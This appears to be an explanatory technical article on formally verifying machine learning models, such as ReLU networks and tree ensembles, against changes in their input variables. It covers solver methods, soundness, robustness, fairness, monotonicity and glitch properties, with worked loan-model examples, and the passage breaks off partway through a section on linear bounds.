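# Formal verification of machine learning models against changes in their input variables: scope, methods and limits

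## Trained models, tests and proofs

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove or disprove that a system meets a precise statement of how it should behave. Engineers have long applied it to circuits, compilers and flight software. More recently, researchers have extended it to machine learning models, programs whose behaviour comes from fitting numbers to data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Many questions concern a model's input variables, the numbers or categories it receives. Can a small change in stated income turn a loan approval into a refusal when everything else about the applicant stays the same? Can a higher water table ever lower a predicted risk of ground failure? A verifier settles such a question for every input in a stated set, not only for those that have been tested.

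### A trained model is a fixed function

During training, an algorithm adjusts a model's internal numbers until the outputs fit the data. After training, the numbers stay fixed, and the model is a mathematical function that computes an output from input variables such as income, age and existing debt. The same input always gives the same output. Often nobody can explain why the numbers have the values they have, but verification is possible without that explanation because it works from the numbers themselves and the arithmetic that connects them, both of which can be inspected.

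Neural networks are one of two families of model that matter here. A neural network consists of layers of small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, that function is $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, whose graph has a single bend at zero. For example, a unit that computes $\max(0, \text{income} - 30{,}000)$ outputs zero for every income up to 30,000 dollars and then rises by one for each further dollar. When many such units are combined, the output can bend in many places but follows a straight line between bends.

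A decision tree is a flowchart that starts by comparing one variable with a threshold, say income with 30,000 dollars. Applicants below the threshold go left, where their debt is compared with 5,000 dollars. The others go right and reach a leaf, which holds a number such as +0.9. The two leaves on the left might hold +0.4 and −1.2. A tree ensemble contains many such trees. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) defines a version that adds up one leaf value from each tree and gives one answer if the total is above zero and the other if it isn't. Such a model has no slopes, because its output stays constant until some variable crosses a threshold, and then it may jump.

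### Ten thousand tests and one bad dollar

Take a made-up loan model with a single input variable, yearly income $x$, anywhere from 0 to 100,000 dollars. The lender refuses an application when the risk score exceeds 1, and suppose that no income in this range ought to lead to a refusal. The model is a ReLU network with three units:

$$s(x) = 0.5 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 61{,}803) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 61{,}804) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 61{,}805)$$

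The score is 0.5 except at incomes between 61,803 and 61,805 dollars, where it rises to 1.5 and falls back. So the model wrongly refuses everyone who earns between 61,803.50 and 61,804.50 dollars, and nobody else.

A tester tries 10,000 incomes, every multiple of $10 from $10 to $100,000, and all of them pass. Random incomes don't help much either. Each draw has a 1 in 100,000 chance of landing in the bad interval, so 10,000 draws all miss it about 90% of the time. A 95% chance of finding the fault would require roughly 300,000 draws. If the fault appeared only when two variables each fell in an interval that narrow, it would require roughly 30 billion.

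Most searches for bad inputs to neural networks follow the slope of the score towards worse values. Such a search would have no slope to follow here unless it started inside a window two dollars wide, because the slope is zero everywhere else. SoundnessBench, a set of problems in the annual competition for network verifiers, is built around this difficulty. Its designers plant failing inputs that standard slope-following searches have trouble finding (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

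Anyone who looked at three units would spot the spike, but nobody can inspect hundreds of units this way. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) faced this problem with ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units, take in the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft and score five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient because the inputs vary continuously, so a fault can lie between any two simulated encounters.

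Testing a model on ten thousand cases drawn from real applicants gives a decent estimate of how often it errs on applicants like them, which a proof about all possible incomes doesn't provide. But the tests guarantee nothing about incomes that weren't in the sample.

### Negating the property

Verification covers all permitted inputs, not just a few cases, by checking whether any of them could violate the property. For the loan model, the property is that every income from 0 to 100,000 gives a score of at most 1. Its negation is that some income in that range gives a score above 1. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes the general method, which combines the permitted input range, the network's arithmetic and the negated property into one list of constraints and uses a solver to search for values that satisfy them all. Any such values are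 a counterexample, and if none can exist, the property is true.

The search for the loan model fits in a table. Each ReLU unit is either off, with output zero, or on. Three units could form eight on/off patterns, but the order of the thresholds rules out four. In each of the remaining four, the score is a straight line.

| Income $x$ | Units on | Score | Above 1? | Above 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
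| up to 61,803 | none | $0.5$ | never | never |
| 61,803 to 61,804 | one | $x - 61{,}802.5$ | if $x > 61{,}803.5$ | only if $x > 61{,}804.5$ |
| 61,804 to 61,805 | two | $61{,}805.5 - x$ | if $x < 61{,}804.5$ | only if $x < 61{,}803.5$ |
| above 61,805 | three | $0.5$ | never | never |

A solver that checks the "Above 1?" column from the top down finds a solution in the second row, for example $x = 61{,}804$ with a score of 1.5. This is a counterexample, which the lender can confirm by running the model once.

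If the property instead allows scores up to 2, no row contains a violation. The two middle rows would exceed 2 only at incomes outside their own ranges, and the other two never exceed 0.5. These four cases cover the infinitely many possible incomes in the range, including fractions of a cent, so together they prove that no income in the range can give a score above 2.

Two kinds of general-purpose solver can do this work on a larger scale. An SMT solver (satisfiability modulo theories) takes a formula that mixes logic with arithmetic and determines whether any values make it true. One component chooses between alternatives, such as whether a ReLU unit is on or off, and another checks whether the resulting arithmetic has a solution. If it has none, the solver goes back and tries a different choice. A MILP solver (mixed-integer linear programming) finds the largest or smallest value of a linear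 quantity under linear constraints when some of the variables must be whole numbers. Variables restricted to 0 or 1 represent the states of ReLU units and the outcomes of threshold comparisons in trees. Because it optimises, a MILP solver can return a quantity as well as a yes or no. Kantchelian and colleagues used one to compute the smallest change to an input that flips a tree ensemble's answer. If that change is bigger than the changes the property permits, the property holds.

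### Proved, violated, unknown

A verifier returns one of three verdicts. "Proved" means that no input in the stated set violates the property. "Violated" means that the verifier found an input in the set that does. "Unknown" means that it established neither, usually because it ran out of time.

Katz and colleagues got proofs, timeouts and violations on the aircraft networks. One property concerned an intruder that is far away and much slower than the drone, and required the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold (low scores are good in this system). Their tool proved it for 41 of the 45 networks, after about four and a half days of computing in total, and ran out of time on the other four. A related property, that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst option in such a situation, was false for 35 of the 36 networks they tried. On reflection, the researchers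 judged this acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. A violated property may therefore mean that the property was stricter than it needed to be, not that the model is faulty.

A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always ends in a proof or a counterexample. Completeness also matters because a verifier that always answered "unknown" would be sound but useless.

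Many fast methods are deliberately incomplete. They compute a range that is certain to contain every possible output but may be wider than the true range. Bound propagation, the leading technique for neural networks, does this layer by layer. If the whole range is acceptable, the property is proved. If part of it is unacceptable, either the model can produce an unacceptable output or the estimate was too loose. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls the second case a false alarm and describes the usual remedy, which is to split the problem into smaller ones, where the estimates are tighter, and try again. Enough splitting can make such a method complete, but time may run out first. Ladner and colleagues describe a trial of the verifier α,β-CROWN, the eventual winner of the 2026 competition, on 60,000 questions about image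 classifiers, in which 2,994 questions (about 5%) were still unanswered after 1,000 seconds each.

An "unknown" wastes time, but a false "proved" could lead someone to use a faulty model. The competition's scoring reflects this, with 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, none for "unknown", and minus 150 for a wrong answer. Wrong answers occur because a program can have bugs even when the method it implements is sound. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) adds that the complex solvers behind some exact methods may contain shortcuts that break soundness. In the 2026 results, the organisers counted one incorrect or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN, which solved 3,164 problems, and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth.

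A violation is also easier for an outsider to check than a proof, because anyone can feed the counterexample to the model. When tools disagree, the organisers therefore require the one that reported a violation to produce a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues say that, as a longer-term goal, verifiers should output their proofs in a form that another program can check.

### Why the check can take so long

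Both kinds of model give rise to checks that are NP-hard. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and none exists unless P = NP, which is still an open question. ("Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.)

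Both proofs start from 3-SAT, the NP-hard problem of finding true/false values that make every clause in a list true, where a typical clause is "A or B or not C". Katz and colleagues write true as 1 and false as 0, and compute each clause with one ReLU unit, as $1 - \max(0,\, 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3))$. This equals 1 if at least one of the three terms $q$ is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network outputs the sum of these values, so checking whether its output can equal the number of clauses solves the 3-SAT problem. (A few extra units deal with inputs between 0 and 1.) Kantchelian and colleagues instead turn each of $m$ clauses into a small tree whose leaf holds $-m$ if the clause is false and 1 if it is true, so a single false clause makes the total negative. A fast method for checking either kind of model would therefore also solve 3-SAT fast.

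Until recently, computer scientists also relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which 3-SAT requires time exponential in the number of variables. Algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic have refuted it, as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) describe in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. They improve only slightly on exponential time, though, and NP-hardness results still hold. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory, so it does not speed up verification in practice.

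NP-hardness describes the worst case, and real models are often easier to verify. On the aircraft networks, Katz and colleagues found that their tool often had to fix the on/off states of only about a tenth of the units to determine the states of all the others.

### Where the methods came from

Formal methods grew out of pen-and-paper proofs about small programs in the late 1960s, and aviation was an early industrial user. Urban and Miné describe how the software standard DO-178C and its supplement DO-333 allowed formal proof in the certification of aircraft software in the 2010s. One tool in use, Astrée, checks C programs of up to a few million lines for run-time errors. Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella built the first verifier for neural networks in 2010 and tried it on a network with three hidden units. Interest grew after 2013 and 2014, when Christian Szegedy, Ian Goodfellow and their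 colleagues published work on adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny, deliberately chosen changes that make an otherwise accurate network give a wrong answer. Kantchelian and colleagues, who presented their exact method for tree ensembles in 2016, found that these models had the same weakness. On handwritten digits, their tree ensembles were about as accurate as the other models they compared and were the easiest to fool. In 2017, Reluplex handled networks about ten times larger than earlier tools could. Some of the original checks on the aircraft networks took days and a few never finished, whereas tools in the 2026 competition had 116 seconds for each check.

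## What is checked: changes to one variable, to several, and across all inputs

A request such as "the model should not be too sensitive to income" is too vague to verify. To turn it into a property that a verifier can check, someone must decide which applicants it covers, how far income may move, whether other variables may move at the same time, and what counts as a different answer. A model can satisfy one version of the property and fail another that sounds similar. In the formulas below, $f(x)$ is the model's prediction for input $x$, such as "approve" or "refuse", $s(x)$ is the score behind that prediction, and $D$ is the domain, the set of all inputs under consideration.

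### One variable, one applicant

The narrowest property starts from a single known input $x$ and lets only variable $i$ change, by at most $\delta$ up or down. The prediction has to stay the same throughout:

$$\text{for all } x' \in D:\quad |x'_i - x_i| \le \delta \ \text{ and } \ x'_j = x_j \text{ for every } j \neq i \ \Rightarrow\ f(x') = f(x)$$

Grese and Pasareanu, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, guidance published by the University of York, measure a prediction's sensitivity to a variable by the smallest change to that variable that alters the prediction. A search can find this number even with a verifier that can only prove or refute that the prediction stays the same for all changes up to a given limit. If the prediction stays the same for all changes of up to 8 dollars, it also stays the same for changes of up to 4, so the search can repeatedly halve the interval containing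 the answer, shrinking it about a thousandfold in ten steps.

The smallest increase in an input that changes a model's output often differs from the smallest decrease that does. Grese and Pasareanu describe an asymmetric check that finds the two separately, which can also reveal biases in a network. For example, the loan model with one bad dollar approves an applicant who earns 61,800 dollars. A raise of just over 3.50 dollars leads to a refusal, but no pay cut does, even down to an income of zero. A symmetric check would give 3.50 dollars as the answer without showing that only raises lead to a refusal.

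The number marks the edge of a safe interval and gives no information about predictions beyond it. The same applicant would get the loan again with a raise of ten dollars. Grese and Pasareanu also treat the number as a clue to how much a variable matters to a prediction, but comparing variables this way only makes sense after rescaling them, since 500 dollars of income and two years of age are in different units.

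### Several variables at once

Local robustness lets every variable move at the same time, each within its own limit $\epsilon_j$:

$$\text{for all } x' \in D:\quad |x'_j - x_j| \le \epsilon_j \text{ for every } j \ \Rightarrow\ f(x') = f(x)$$

The permitted inputs form a box around $x$. A targeted check forbids only one wrong answer. Grese and Pasareanu's example is a model that predicts whether a driver will react slowly, at medium speed or fast. If mistaking fast for medium is acceptable, the check only has to prove that no input in the box around a fast-reacting driver gets the label "slow".

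It is tempting to check the variables one by one and conclude that the model is robust to all of them. A model with two variables shows why this doesn't work. Let the score be

$$s(x_1, x_2) = 1 - x_1 - x_2$$

with approval whenever the score is above 0. The applicant starts at $(0, 0)$ with a score of 1, and each variable may move by up to 0.6 either way. If only $x_1$ moves, the score never falls below $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$, so the approval stands. The same is true of $x_2$. But if both rise by 0.6, the score is $1 - 0.6 - 0.6 = -0.2$ and the model refuses.

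The two single-variable proofs cover only two line segments through the starting point, whereas the box is the whole square. The refusals are in one corner of the square, in a triangle that takes up 1/72 of its area. The gap between the single-variable and joint limits widens with more variables. If twenty variables each lower the score in this way, any one of them can safely move by almost 1 on its own, but when all twenty move together, the safe limit for each is just under 0.05. The separate effects can be added up in a linear model, but not in trees or neural networks. For example, if a tree refuses an applicant only when $x_1$ and $x_2$ both exceed 0.5, changing either variable alone from $(0, 0)$ leaves the score unchanged.

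A proof for the box implies every single-variable proof inside it. The box includes every input reached by moving $x_1$ alone by up to 0.6, so if no input in the box changes the prediction, none of those inputs does either. For the same reason, a proof for a large box also covers every smaller box around the same input. A lender who can run only one check should therefore check the box. If that check fails, single-variable checks can still help show whether one variable is enough to cause the failure or whether it takes a combination.

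### Any applicant at all

A proof about one applicant guarantees nothing about the next. Global feature sensitivity does away with the starting input. Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, call a model sensitive to a chosen set of variables $F$ if two inputs anywhere in the domain agree on every other variable and receive different predictions:

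$$\text{there exist } x, x' \in D:\quad x_j = x'_j \text{ for every } j \notin F \ \text{ and } \ f(x) \neq f(x')$$

The chosen variables may take any values in their ranges, so the change need not be small. Slides on the same work, *Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, give an example of two 25-year-old men who differ only in spending, 55,000 against 50,000. The model approves one man's loan and refuses the other's, both with high confidence.

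The two-variable model above shows that a global proof requires more than a local one. Let both variables range from −0.6 to 0.6. At $(0, 0)$, no change to $x_1$ alone alters the prediction. At $(0, 0.5)$, raising $x_1$ to 0.6 lowers the score from 0.5 to −0.1 and changes the prediction. The model is therefore globally sensitive to $x_1$, although the local check at $(0, 0)$ ended in a proof.

Global proofs about single variables can be combined to cover joint changes, unlike local proofs. Suppose that changing $x_1$ alone never alters the prediction anywhere in a box, and that the same holds for $x_2$. Any joint change to the two can be made in two steps, first $x_1$ and then $x_2$, and neither step alters the prediction. A model that passes this test for every variable must therefore make the same prediction for every input in the box.

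Any useful model is sensitive to at least some of its variables. A lender, for example, wants income to affect decisions. A proof of insensitivity therefore matters mainly for variables that should never decide the outcome.

### How large a difference counts

Under the bare definition, all changes of prediction count equally, even when the score only moves from just above the dividing line to just below it. Ahmad and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tiny model of two trees that recommends television shows based on three variables. Raising the third variable from 14 to 17 moves one viewer's score only from −1.1 to 0.7. Raising the first from 6 to 8 moves another viewer's score from 10.1 to −9.9, turning an almost certain yes into an almost certain no.

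To tell such cases apart, they add a margin $p$. The sigmoid function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$ converts a score into a probability between 0 and 1, and a pair counts only if

$$\sigma(s(x)) \ge 0.5 + p \quad \text{and} \quad \sigma(s(x')) \le 0.5 - p$$

The television scores of −1.1 and 0.7 correspond to probabilities of about 25% and 67%. With $p = 0.15$, the value used in the experiments, the thresholds are 35% and 65%, so this pair still counts, but with $p = 0.2$ it does not. The pair with scores of 10.1 and −9.9 counts for almost any margin up to 0.5. With a margin, however, proofs about single variables no longer combine into a proof about several, because two changes that are each too small to cross the gap can cross it together.

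Global robustness, which requires any two nearby inputs to get the same prediction, can't do without some such device. Wherever a model with continuous inputs switches from one answer to the other, there are inputs on either side of the boundary that lie as close together as one likes. Only a model that always gives the same answer would pass. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, therefore apply the requirement only where the network's confidence, the probability it assigns to its preferred answer, exceeds a threshold $\kappa$:

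$$\text{for all } x, x' \in D:\quad |x_j - x'_j| \le \epsilon_j \text{ for every } j \ \text{ and } \ \mathrm{conf}(x) > \kappa \ \Rightarrow\ f(x) = f(x')$$

On a small credit-risk network, they found counterexamples for thresholds below 0.7 and proofs for thresholds above 0.75, even when the two inputs could be far apart. Their condition is stricter than a margin like the one Ahmad and colleagues use, because a violation needs only one confident prediction instead of two.

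A single sensitive pair is also weak evidence about a whole model. It may be a rare exception, and it may look nothing like real data, as Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*. The thresholds in a tree ensemble divide the input space into finitely many cells, each with a constant score. Instead of finding one pair, the tool in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many cells have at least one partner that differs only in the chosen variables and whose score differs by more than a set amount.

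In tests on models trained on US census data, the number of sensitive cells fell clearly as regularisation increased, with a negligible effect on accuracy. Regularisation is a penalty during training that discourages needlessly complicated trees. A yes-or-no check could not have shown this gradual decline.

### Protected attributes

If the chosen variable is sex, race or age, a sensitive pair is two people who match on every other recorded variable but get different decisions. This connects the property to individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar outcomes, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues formalised in 2012. Other researchers call the same thing causal discrimination. Ahmad and colleagues accept both as valid uses of their definition but prefer the neutral word "sensitivity". They caution that this is only one of many competing definitions of fairness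 in machine learning.

A model that doesn't receive race as an input automatically passes a check that changes only race, even if it relies on postcodes that largely reveal race. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) allows for this by letting proxy variables change along with the protected ones. But if the postcode also carries legitimate information, such as flood risk for a home insurer, this stricter property may rule out a sensible model. Neither property limits how far approval rates may differ between groups. A violation is, however, easy to understand and hard to explain away, because it consists of two specific people who receive different decisions.

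Athavale and colleagues checked this kind of fairness on small neural networks with up to 50 units. They let the protected attribute take any other value, required all other categorical variables to match, and let other numerical variables differ slightly. For the credit network, they proved in 10 to 12 seconds that neither sex nor age changes the answer when confidence is above 0.5. With only two answers, the preferred one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so this threshold excludes almost nobody.

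A network trained on data from COMPAS, a commercial system that judges and parole officers use to estimate the risk of reoffending, did much worse. Changing a defendant's sex altered predictions at every confidence level. Changing ethnicity still altered them at 99% confidence, and a proof was possible only above 99.9%, after nearly three hours of computing. Such a proof is a weak assurance because it doesn't cover any defendant whose prediction has lower confidence.

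Devos and colleagues treat the question as an optimisation problem. For example, an insurer may want to know which attribute most affects the health scores of middle-aged women. For each attribute, the solver looks for two such women who differ only in that attribute and whose scores are as far apart as possible. The attribute with the largest difference is the dominant one, and if it is a protected attribute, the insurer has reason to take precautions. This method ranks the variables, whereas a yes-or-no check might show only that the model is sensitive to all of them.

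### Direction

Often the objection is not that a variable matters but that it works the wrong way round. Monotonicity requires the score never to fall when variable $i$ rises and everything else stays the same:

$$\text{for all } x, x' \in D:\quad x_i \le x'_i \ \text{ and } \ x_j = x'_j \text{ for every } j \neq i \ \Rightarrow\ s(x) \le s(x')$$

For variables that should lower the score, the last inequality is reversed. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, applies the property to earthquakes, where stronger shaking should never reduce the predicted risk of ground failure. In the loan model, a higher income should never increase the risk score, but raising income from 61,803 to 61,804 increases the score from 0.5 to 1.5.

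A monotone model can be extremely sensitive to small changes in its input. A model that refuses everyone who earns less than 30,000 dollars and approves everyone else is monotone in income, but a one-dollar difference can change its decision. Conversely, a risk score that moves up and down between 0.2 and 0.4 as income rises is not monotone, but these movements never change a decision if the model refuses only applicants who score 1 or more. Some researchers therefore require only the final prediction to be monotone, which is a weaker condition than requiring a monotone score.

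Body temperature is dangerous when it is too high or too low, so a good medical model should fail a monotonicity check on temperature. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) note in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* that many relationships are monotone only within certain ranges, if at all. A verifier can still check each of those ranges separately.

### Rules that fix the answer

All the properties so far compare the model's answers with one another, so nobody has to know the right answer. A model that approves everyone would pass them all. Threshold rules and joint rules instead state what the answer must be in a particular region. A lender might insist that nobody with an income above 80,000 dollars and a debt below 1,000 dollars should ever exceed the refusal limit of 1:

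$$\text{for all } x \in D:\quad x_{\text{income}} > 80{,}000 \ \text{ and } \ x_{\text{debt}} < 1{,}000 \ \Rightarrow\ s(x) \le 1$$

With only the income condition, this is a threshold rule on a single variable. Adding the debt condition makes it a joint rule, which is weaker because it covers fewer applicants. A proof of the income rule would therefore also prove the joint rule. In the extreme case, no input in the domain can meet a rule's conditions. The verifier will report such a rule as proved, but the proof shows nothing about the model's behaviour, so it is worth checking first that some input meets the conditions.

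Some training tools, including the one for XGBoost, a popular kind of tree ensemble, can force a model to be monotone in chosen variables. Kumar explains that this doesn't guarantee a threshold rule, because the constraint controls the direction in which a variable moves the score but not how high the score is. Even if a higher income always lowers the risk score, an applicant who earns 90,000 dollars may still exceed the limit because other variables raise the score enough. Constraints that act on one variable at a time also can't express a condition on two variables together. Both kinds of rule therefore have to be checked on the finished model.

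### Why some checks need two copies of the model

A single run of the model can expose a broken threshold rule. If an applicant with a high income and little debt gets a score of 1.2, that settles it. No single run can show that a model violates monotonicity, because a score of 1.2 is neither too high nor too low until there is another score to compare it with. This affects what the solver has to look for once it has the negated property:

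| Property | What the solver looks for | Copies of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Local sensitivity to variable $i$ | an input that differs from the given one only in $i$, by at most $\delta$, and gets another prediction | 1 |
| Local robustness | an input in the box around the given one that gets another prediction | 1 |
| Threshold or joint rule | an input that meets the conditions and gets a forbidden score | 1 |
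| Global feature sensitivity | two inputs that agree outside $F$ and get different predictions | 2 |
| Monotonicity | two inputs that differ only in $i$, where the higher value gets the lower score | 2 |

Local checks also compare two inputs, but one of them is known in advance, so its prediction is a constant that takes one run to compute. In a global check both inputs are unknown, so the solver needs a full set of constraints for each. Athavale and colleagues place two identical copies of a network side by side and treat the pair as one larger network with input $(x, x')$ and output $(f(x), f(x'))$. This technique, called self-composition, comes from program verification, where it is used, for example, to check that a program doesn't leak secrets. An ordinary verifier can then check the larger network. Athavale and colleagues used Marabou, a solver-based tool for neural networks, after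 adding an approximation of the function that computes confidence.

For the two-variable model, the question whether $x_1$ alone can change the prediction becomes this list of constraints, with all variables between −0.6 and 0.6:

$$s = 1 - x_1 - x_2, \qquad s' = 1 - x'_1 - x'_2, \qquad x_2 = x'_2, \qquad s > 0, \qquad s' \le 0$$

The first two constraints encode the two copies of the model. The third forces the copies to agree on $x_2$, the variable held fixed, and the last two require opposite predictions. One solution is $x_2 = x'_2 = 0.5$ with $x_1 = 0$ and $x'_1 = 0.6$, the same counterexample as before. Deleting the third constraint is enough to check whether the model is sensitive to both variables jointly.

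The second copy makes the check much harder. A network with 300 ReLU units becomes one with 600, and the number of conceivable on/off patterns rises from $2^{300}$ to $2^{600}$. Varshney and colleagues add that methods for local checks use shortcuts that require knowing one of the inputs. For tree ensembles, Ahmad and colleagues proved that global sensitivity is NP-hard even when only one variable may change.

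### Which variables guarantee an answer

A refused applicant may want to know which facts about them settled the matter. A formal abductive explanation is a smallest set of variables that guarantees the prediction as long as they keep their current values, whatever the other variables do. For an input $x$, the set $S$ must satisfy

$$\text{for all } x' \in D:\quad x'_j = x_j \text{ for every } j \in S \ \Rightarrow\ f(x') = f(x)$$

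and must stop doing so if any variable is taken out. This is local robustness in a lopsided box, where the variables in $S$ can't move at all and the others can move across their whole range. An ordinary verifier can therefore find such a set. It starts with every variable held fixed and releases them one at a time, keeping each one free if the guarantee still holds and fixing it again if not. With twenty variables this takes twenty checks.

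In the two-variable model, with both variables between −0.6 and 0.6, the applicant at $(0, 0)$ has two such explanations. If $x_1$ stays at 0, the score can't fall below 0.4, so $x_1$ alone guarantees approval. By the same argument, so does $x_2$. A prediction may therefore have more than one explanation. Contrastive explanations instead look for a smallest set of variables whose change could alter the prediction. Here that set contains both variables, since changing only one can't alter the prediction. Ahmad and colleagues stress that both kinds of explanation concern one input, whereas global sensitivity concerns all inputs.

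Formal explanations have these guarantees, unlike more common methods such as SHAP, which estimates how much each variable contributed to a prediction. Kumar cites a proof by Huang and Marques-Silva that SHAP can give importance to irrelevant variables and none to relevant ones.

### Glitches

The loan model's answer flips to a refusal and straight back as income rises. Chandra and colleagues call such a swing a glitch, and neither robustness nor monotonicity quite captures it. In their example, a university rejects students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. A robustness check would also flag a sensible cut-off grade, because it separates students with almost equal grades. A cut-off is not a glitch, because the output does not change back.

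Formally, a glitch consists of three inputs $x^-$, $x$ and $x^+$ that differ only in variable $i$, with $x$ between the other two. The score at $x$ must lie either below both of the outer scores or above both, and the swing must be steep:

$$\frac{\min\{\,|s(x) - s(x^-)|,\ |s(x) - s(x^+)|\,\}}{|x^+_i - x^-_i|} \ \ge\ \alpha$$

The largest $\alpha$ for which this holds is the glitch's magnitude. In the loan model, incomes of 61,803, 61,804 and 61,805 dollars have scores of 0.5, 1.5 and 0.5. Both jumps are 1 and the outer incomes are 2 dollars apart, so the magnitude is 0.5.

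A monotone model has no glitches, because its score never reverses direction as the input increases. Robustness limits the size of glitches but does not rule them out. If the score never changes by more than $L$ per unit of input, no glitch can have a magnitude above $L/2$. This is because the middle input lies within half the total distance of at least one of its neighbours, and the score can change by at most $L$ times that half between the two. The loan model's score changes by at most 1 per dollar, so the limit is 1/2, and its glitch reaches that limit.

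Chandra and colleagues found a glitch in a tree ensemble that they had trained to detect breast cancer. With all other variables fixed at certain values, a tiny increase in the average number of concave points along cell boundaries made the predicted likelihood of cancer drop sharply, and a further tiny increase made it rise sharply again. More concave points usually indicate a higher risk. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this behaviour was anomalous.

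The evidence is more mixed on whether glitches pick out real faults better than robustness violations do. Chandra and colleagues called a robustness violation "anticipated" if the nearby training data contained both answers, which suggests that the change in prediction was justified. In one diabetes model, 389 of 392 violations were anticipated, and a search around the same test points found only 23 glitches. But in a model trained on the standard benchmark ijcnn1, only 35 of 258 violations were anticipated and 137 were not, while the search found 34 glitches. If unanticipated violations are the real faults, a search for glitches alone would have missed most of them in that model.

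Chandra and colleagues' tool searches an entire domain using three copies of the model's variables, one for each input. It found a glitch in at least one variable of each of the 15 tree ensembles in their main experiment. However, the threshold was low, a magnitude of 0.001 with all variables rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The largest glitches it found in the models ranged from 0.001 to 2.66. Chandra and colleagues suspect that most glitches arise where the training data are sparse, but have not yet tested this.

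## How the check is done for neural networks

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to check by hand, and it is enough to show how the main methods work:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2 + 0.5$$

Suppose the network approves an application whenever $y$ is above 0. At the input $(1, 0)$, the hidden units output 1 and 0, so $y = 1.5$ and the network approves. The property to check is that $y$ stays above 0 when $x_1$ moves by up to 1 in either direction, from 0 to 2, while $x_2$ stays at 0.

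It does. With $x_2 = 0$, the first unit outputs $x_1$, and the second stays off until $x_1$ reaches 1. The output rises from 0.5 to 1.5 as $x_1$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1.5 because both units rise together and their effects on the output cancel. A verifier has to answer the same question for networks with thousands of units, too many for anyone to trace one by one.

### Interval bounds

The simplest kind of bound propagation computes an interval for each unit from the intervals of the units before it. Here $x_1$ lies between 0 and 2, so $h_1$ does too. The second unit's input, $x_1 - 1$, lies between −1 and 1, so $h_2$ lies between 0 and 1. The lower bound on the output uses the smallest $h_1$ and the largest $h_2$, which gives $0 - 1 + 0.5 = -0.5$. The upper bound uses the largest $h_1$ and the smallest $h_2$, which gives $2 - 0 + 0.5 = 2.5$.

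These limits are sound, since $y$ never leaves the interval from −0.5 to 2.5. But the interval includes negative numbers, so the verdict is "unknown". The lower limit is too low because it combines $h_1 = 0$, which happens only at $x_1 = 0$, with $h_2 = 1$, which happens only at $x_1 = 2$. The calculation treats the two units as independent, although both depend on $x_1$. In a deep network, the excess width this creates builds up from layer to layer.

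Splitting the range of $x_1$ in the middle solves the problem:

| Range of $x_1$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 2.5 | unknown |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 to 1.5 | proved |
| 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 2.5 | proved |

The two halves cover the whole range, so proving the property on each half proves it for the whole range. Splitting works well when few variables change. Halving each of five variables once makes 32 boxes, but halving each of thirty makes about a billion. Even a small colour image has 3,072 input values. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research centre CEA-List, therefore splits inputs only on smaller problems, according to its developers in the competition report by Ladner and colleagues.

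### Linear bounds

A better method keeps each limit as a formula in the input variables for as long as possible. How well this works depends on how many units are unstable, meaning that they could be either on or off within the permitted inputs. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) describes unstable units as the main source of imprecision. A stable unit is always on or always off, so it acts as a straight line or as zero and causes no imprecision. In the example, $h_1$ is stable and $h_2$ is unstable.

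If an unstable unit's input $z$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, the bent graph of the ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

For $h_2$, with $l = -1$, $u = 1$ and $z = x_1 - 1$, this simplifies to $h_2 \le x_1/2$. Substituting it into the output gives

$$y = x_1 - h_2 + 0.5 \ \ge\ x_1 - \tfrac{x_1}{2} + 0.5 = 0.5 + \tfrac{x_1}{2} \ \ge\ 0.5$$

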